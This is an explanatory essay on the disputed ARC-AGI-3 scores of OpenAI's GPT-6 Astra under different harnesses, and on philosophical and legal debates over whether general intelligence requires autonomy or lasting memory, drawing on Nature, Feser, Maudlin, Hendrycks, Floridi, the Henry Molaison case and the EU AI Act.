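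Astra is not the only system to have scored high. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

### Which harness gives the fairer test?

ARC Prize prefers a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to preserve, which the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to do. A common interface also makes the models easier to compare, because if each company used its own context features, a low score might reflect a poor summarizer more than a poor model.

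The foundation also worried from the start that people would build their own understanding of the games into the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers developed using three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Wang and colleagues likewise found that, with the same budget, revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80%. Such gains reflect preparation for the test as well as the model's general ability.

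That worry applies much less to the Provider Adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarizing long histories are useful in almost any long task, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. TNW notes that any developer can use the OpenAI features involved, and Lencevicius ran the Gemini equivalent himself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is therefore misleading when it calls the Provider Adapter inaccessible to rival developers.

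OpenAI argues that a test should match how a model is trained and deployed. Its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Their training didn't prepare them to have that reasoning removed after each move. The human baseline also supports this argument, because the volunteers had no scratchpad but could still remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

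The meaning of "as deployed" changes as products do, though. Along with Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows, so that it relies less on summaries. A future test that matched deployment would have to include that feature too. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products, behind the interface that developers use.

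The Provider Adapter is the better guide to what Astra can do for someone who uses OpenAI's tools as intended. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models and with older models tested in the same way. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. As TNW points out, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

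### The claims that AGI had arrived

On September 3, the day Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. According to Live Science, he added, "I think it might be about this model." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials contained no such formal claim.

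The benchmark's makers didn't agree that Astra had reached AGI. They had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on private games the system had never seen, and Astra did so on the semi-private set with the Provider Adapter. But they had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

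Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, took a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games. He thought the main unknown was how robust that ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. METR later found that recent models did worse on work requiring judgement, which is consistent with that expectation.

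Neither harness tested whether Astra could keep working towards a goal for weeks or would start anything unprompted. Both harnesses called the model again after every move and told it to win. Whether these untested abilities matter for AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Puzzle games are weak evidence of either autonomy or the ability to outperform humans at such work.

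## The dispute over whether general intelligence requires autonomy or memory

OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so a model that only answers questions can't qualify. Seven months before Astra's launch, four academics argued in *Nature* that intelligence doesn't require autonomy and that existing language models were already generally intelligent. Business leaders were making similar claims. Jensen Huang announced AGI in March 2026, six months before he greeted Astra as AGI. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that people disagreed about what the term meant.

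### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, begin with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They explain this in terms of breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think it is enough that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

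Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We judge this from what people say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same kind of evidence should count equally for a machine.
4. Current models provide at least as much of it as we demand of people.

Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, for which they can point to a 2025 experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because hardly any human reaches it.

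They also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, humanlike thinking, or superhuman abilities. They think a physical body is unnecessary too. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

Most of this is persuasive, because a standard that no person meets can't be the standard for human-level intelligence. But the same method doesn't work for autonomy, because it's very hard to find an intelligent person who has never formed a goal, even though many make mistakes or know no physics.

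### What they say about agency and memory

Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a language model to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when someone consults it. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of what intelligence is.

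This answer didn't satisfy everyone who liked the rest of the argument. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a mostly sympathetic response, calls autonomy "probably the strongest remaining objection", because forming goals and acting on them feels like a core part of intelligence. Will Conner made the objection more precise in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary of the debate on the philosophy site Daily Nous. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and pursue them adaptively. He also noted that autonomy could be necessary for intelligence without being part of what intelligence is, so the last point in the answer above doesn't resolve the objection.

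It helps to separate three things that people mean by autonomy here:

- **Starting without a prompt.** This depends largely on the harness, as OpenClaw's heartbeat showed. If general intelligence required self-starting, an owner could give a system general intelligence by adding a timer, which is hard to believe.
- **Choosing a final aim.** People usually supply this for AI systems, although Szeider's agents took up projects when a harness kept calling them without a task.
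- **Working out intermediate aims.** A system that can't do this will fail at many cognitive tasks, so this ability has a good claim to be part of general intelligence. Current models have it to some extent, since the players of ARC-AGI-3 had to discover for themselves what counted as winning.

The oracle comparison is a good answer to the first point. It doesn't address the third, and Conner's objection is mostly about the third.

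The paper also answers two other objections that bear on memory. One is that models make things up, and the paper replies that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. The other is that models need far more examples than children do, and the paper replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. Both replies are reasonable, but they are about unreliable memory and slow learning. They don't address a model that keeps nothing from one call to the next after its training ends, whereas the slow chess master can still learn from new games.

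### Whether good answers are evidence of intelligence

Some critics reject the definition on which the argument rests. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that it is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as those that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad. Defining gold as a yellowish metal doesn't distinguish it from pyrite, and he thinks defining intelligence by performance likewise can't distinguish it from mimicry. Finally, he argues that skill at mathematics or science follows from intelligence but isn't its essence, which he takes to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

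Feser then argues that AI is certainly mimicry. He compares it to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however impressive the trick, because magicians use ordinary methods. Computers, he says, respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better programs only produce better simulations.

The point about definitions is fair, though it matters less if one reads the *Nature* paper as offering evidence rather than a complete definition. The magic comparison is weaker. We know how a card trick works, but Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, one of the paper's authors, as saying that we don't understand why language models succeed. A brain cell also responds only to physical signals, as far as anyone can tell, so Feser needs a further argument to show why brains can grasp meaning and computers can't. He develops one in a book, but many philosophers reject its premises.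 Even if a machine set its own goals and remembered everything, Feser would still consider it a simulation.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related objection on Daily Nous, using an old thought experiment. A large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence can't consist of behaviour alone, and that it matters how a system produces its answers.

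The lookup-table argument shows that intelligence and good output are different things, but not that output is poor evidence of intelligence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible messages of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no real system can be such a table. If a system answers new questions well, it must be doing something other than looking up complete replies, and the disagreement is about whether that counts as intelligence. Maudlin says the table's size is irrelevant because his argument is conceptual. That is true when defining intelligence, but the size still matters when judging whether output is evidence of it.

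In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to judge language models by whether their text looks thoughtful, because engineers optimize them to produce text that does. He makes an exception for programming, because code either runs or doesn't. By that reasoning, the Turing-test tier is weak evidence, while a working program or a correct proof is much stronger.

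### Whether general intelligence is one thing

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the question itself is faulty. In *Turing cycles* (2026), he calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. He also objects to the *Nature* article's move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", because the second term brings to mind superintelligence and science-fiction robots, even though the article rejects both meanings.

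Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop a similar view in more detail, although they were responding to the philosopher Susan Schneider, not to the *Nature* comment. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The more kinds of goal and environment a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. There is no neutral way to count or weight these goals and environments, so any single score is arbitrary, and equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

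They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI can combine superhuman ability in one area with mistakes that hardly anyone would make. A single odd failure therefore doesn't prove that an AI lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A single impressive result doesn't prove general intelligence either. They mention that current models score above the human average on IQ tests, but a high score that may go along with other abilities in people needn't do so in a machine.

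On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether general intelligence *requires* memory. A system without lasting memory can achieve fewer goals than the same system with it, and is less general to that extent. A system that can't pursue a goal without help is less general for the same reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't require a system to choose its own goals, since they call AI intelligent while noting that its makers impose its goals. Their view is the most convincing of the replies, but it won't help anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer, such as a regulator or the parties to a contract that mentions AGI.

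### Whether the older definitions required autonomy

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the *Nature* article weakens the term AGI. They say the original standards included reliable performance in unfamiliar situations and "autonomous goal-directed behavior", while language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set tasks and correct results. They wrote this before the long-running agents and ARC-AGI-3 scores of autumn 2026, so their claim about long chains of reasoning now needs qualifying.

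They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is worth looking at because it is exact. It gives an agent the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The agent's policy, π, is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

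The definition is about agents, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, but the rewards come from the environment, so an agent can score highly without choosing a final aim of its own. It does have to find out what brings rewards and act accordingly, which is the third kind of autonomy in the list above.

Forgetting lowers an agent's score on this measure, but the measure has no cutoff below which an agent stops being intelligent. Suppose that in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, an agent sees which of ten doors hides a prize, then has to wait a long time before choosing one. An agent that remembers the door gets a reward of 1. One that has forgotten must guess and gets 0.1 on average, which lowers its total score by 0.9 × 2⁻²⁰. It loses a little more in every other environment where early information matters later.

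Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *K* also depends on the programming language used to describe environments, so even this formula contains an arbitrary choice of weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

### Floridi: agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds nearly the opposite of the *Nature* view. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that language models are a new kind of agent that can complete tasks successfully without any intelligence. A dishwasher, similarly, cleans plates without understanding anything about them. Floridi thinks AI can succeed without intelligence even at tasks that require it from people, who tend to assume that a machine would need it too.

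In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, Floridi held that an agent must interact with its environment, be able to change its state without a direct stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it responds. A plain chat model has trouble meeting the second condition because it does nothing until someone calls it. An OpenClaw assistant comes closer because it has a timer and can edit its own instructions. So if AI has agency in this sense, the agency belongs to the whole system, of which the model is only a part.

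The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The *Nature* article denies that models form independent goals, but Floridi's concept of agency requires less than that, so they could both be right about agency. They disagree about whether doing a task well is evidence of understanding, and therefore about intelligence, as do Feser and the *Nature* article. Both sides agree that a system can have agency or intelligence without the other.

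### Four more definitions

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), rate AI systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman". They put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI". Autonomy has a separate scale, from tool to independent agent, because a developer can choose to deploy a capable system as just a tool. They don't rate memory separately, but their idea of generality includes the ability to learn new skills, and learning is hard without retaining something.

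Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), count memory directly. They define AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and base their test on a leading psychological theory of human abilities. It covers ten, each worth 10 points out of 100:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
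- storing long-term memories
- retrieving stored knowledge
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, though many products have gained memory features since then.

How much a lack of memory counts against a system depends on how its ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, which gives GPT-5 57%. Leaving out memory storage, where it scores zero, would raise that to 57 out of 90, or 63%. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, so that strengths elsewhere can't make up for a total failure in one area, would give zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a severe form of amnesia, and that a very long context window can hide the problem without solving it.

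In September 2026, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, wrote that "AGI is AI that learns continuously" and that current language models don't. Reece (2026), who quotes him, accepts the definition but thinks that models' stored memory has become "almost indistinguishable from learning". Reece's coding agent has a memory folder with 7 megabytes of small text files, and he finds it incredible how much the agent knows.

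Whether Reece is right depends on which thing is supposed to be intelligent. The model's weights don't change when the folder grows, so the model has learned nothing, but the system of model, harness and folder behaves differently tomorrow because of what happened today. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, complained that the debate skips this question. He saw no natural reason to treat GPT-5, or one conversation with it, as a single entity. Even for the whole system, keeping a folder of notes is only part of what learning normally involves. The notes can preserve facts and advice, but the model has to find and apply them each time, whereas a person who has practised something can usually just do it.

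Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI*, an essay by the company's chief executive, Dan Shipper, proposes that AGI arrives "when it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". Shipper likes this test because anyone can observe whether people leave their agents on. He thinks passing it would require continuous learning, good memory, the ability to set and keep useful goals, proactive communication, and enough reliability for people to trust the agent.

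Those are sensible things to want, but the test doesn't guarantee them. A reader, Stefan Wirth, replied that people also keep servers and fridges on all the time. OpenClaw makes the problem worse because its owners already leave it on all day, though the model runs only briefly. If only the gateway must run continuously, agents may have met the definition in early 2026. If the model itself must, cheaper tokens could bring about AGI without any change in what the model can do.

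| Definition | Must it act without a prompt? | Must it form new lasting memories? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | Not stated as a condition |
| Morris and colleagues | No, autonomy is rated separately | Only so far as learning new skills needs it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes, for 10 points out of 100 |
| Thompson | No | Yes, if continuous learning counts as memory |
| Every | Yes | Yes, in practice |
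| OpenAI's Charter | Yes, it must be "highly autonomous" | Not mentioned |

### The oracle

An oracle that correctly answered any question in any subject, but only when asked, and did nothing else, would have no autonomy in the sense of starting things. Many people would still call it intelligent. If they are right, a definition like OpenAI's requires more than intelligence.

The example supports the argument less than it seems to. The historical oracle at Delphi spoke through a priestess, who had aims of her own and a life outside the temple. The argument in *Nature* therefore needs an oracle that only answers questions. But then we can no longer rely on the familiar human example, and someone who shares Maudlin's view will want to know how the system finds its answers. If it uses a look-up table, Maudlin would say it has no intelligence at all.

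The oracle example also depends on which questions the oracle can answer. An oracle that can explain how to run a shop for a year, including what to do if the supplier fails, has to work out intermediate goals and keep them consistent. It has much of the ability that an autonomous agent needs but doesn't act on it. An oracle that can recite facts but can't answer such questions lacks autonomy in a more serious way, and it's unclear whether we would call it generally intelligent. So the example shows that intelligence doesn't require acting unprompted, but not that intelligence is possible without the ability to plan, because an oracle impressive enough to convince us already has that ability.

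The example also doesn't show whether an oracle could run the shop as well as it describes doing so. Vending-Bench showed that a model can be capable of each step and still go off course. The original definition requires a system to be able to do almost all human cognitive tasks, and staying on course for months is arguably one of them. Daniel Story, another Daily Nous commenter, found a similar tension in the authors' treatment of bodies, since they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it biased to count some of the things humans do.

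### Henry Molaison

In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new lasting memories of facts or events, although he kept many from earlier in his life. He could follow a conversation but forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere. He told the psychologist Brenda Milner, "Every day is alone in itself." Yet his IQ was 112 two years after the operation, compared with 104 before it.

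Molaison looks like a clear counterexample to any definition that requires forming new memories, since few people would say that the operation took away his general intelligence. Thompson's definition seems to exclude him, and he would lose at least 10 points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. On Daily Nous, David Duffy similarly compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and added that people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent.

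There are several reasons not to apply this conclusion directly to AI. First, Molaison had 27 years of ordinary learning before he lost the ability to form new memories. His case shows that intelligence can survive that loss, but it doesn't show whether intelligence could have developed without new memories. This objection has only limited force against language models, because their training is something like his earlier life, a period of extensive learning that then ended.

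Molaison also hadn't stopped learning altogether. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Molaison improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. Thompson could therefore say that Molaison did learn continuously, at least in some respects. An AI agent with a notes folder is almost his opposite, because it can look up what happened yesterday, but its underlying skill stays the same until somebody trains the model again.

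His IQ score is also less conclusive than it looks. An IQ test consists of short problems presented one at a time, so it hardly tests the kind of memory he had lost. He needed care for the rest of his life and couldn't have managed a project that lasted a week. One can describe him as a man with normal intelligence and a terrible memory, or as a man whose intelligence had become less general. The facts fit both descriptions, so they can't be used to choose between definitions of general intelligence.

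The Algorithmic Bridge's *They die every day* quotes the writer Gwern, who uses amnesia to argue the opposite. He calls language models "truly amnesiac" and says he knows of no person with this kind of amnesia who has produced a major new idea. Amnesia might explain a lack of great discoveries by language models, but very few people have amnesia this severe, and very few people without it produce major new ideas either. Even if Gwern is right, discovery belongs to a tier of evidence that the *Nature* article doesn't require.

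Natangelo (2025) suggests assessing continuity separately from intelligence. His Narrative Continuity Test assesses whether a language model remains the same interlocutor over time and across gaps between conversations, using criteria that include memory, lasting goals and a stable role. A system could do badly on the test and still solve hard problems, as Molaison did in Milner's tests despite his amnesia.

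### What the law uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats autonomy and generality separately. Article 3 defines an AI *system* partly by autonomy, as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act's introductory text explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. This standard is undemanding, and a system can meet it without choosing its own goals. A simple thermostat has autonomy in this sense but falls outside the definition of an AI system because it only follows rules that people wrote.

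Under the same definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that learns nothing once it is in use can still be an AI system.

The Act instead defines a general-purpose AI *model* by its breadth, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition mentions neither autonomy nor memory. Because breadth is hard to measure, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a rough indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that exceed this threshold but handle only a narrow task, because the amount of computation used in training doesn't measure how many things a model can do.

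The Act's definitions determine who has legal duties, not whether a general-purpose model is intelligent. But they fit the way an agent is built. A company that trains a model and offers it to others can have duties because of the model's generality, even if the model never acts unprompted. A second company that adds a harness, tools and a timer may be providing an AI system, with duties that depend largely on how the system is used.
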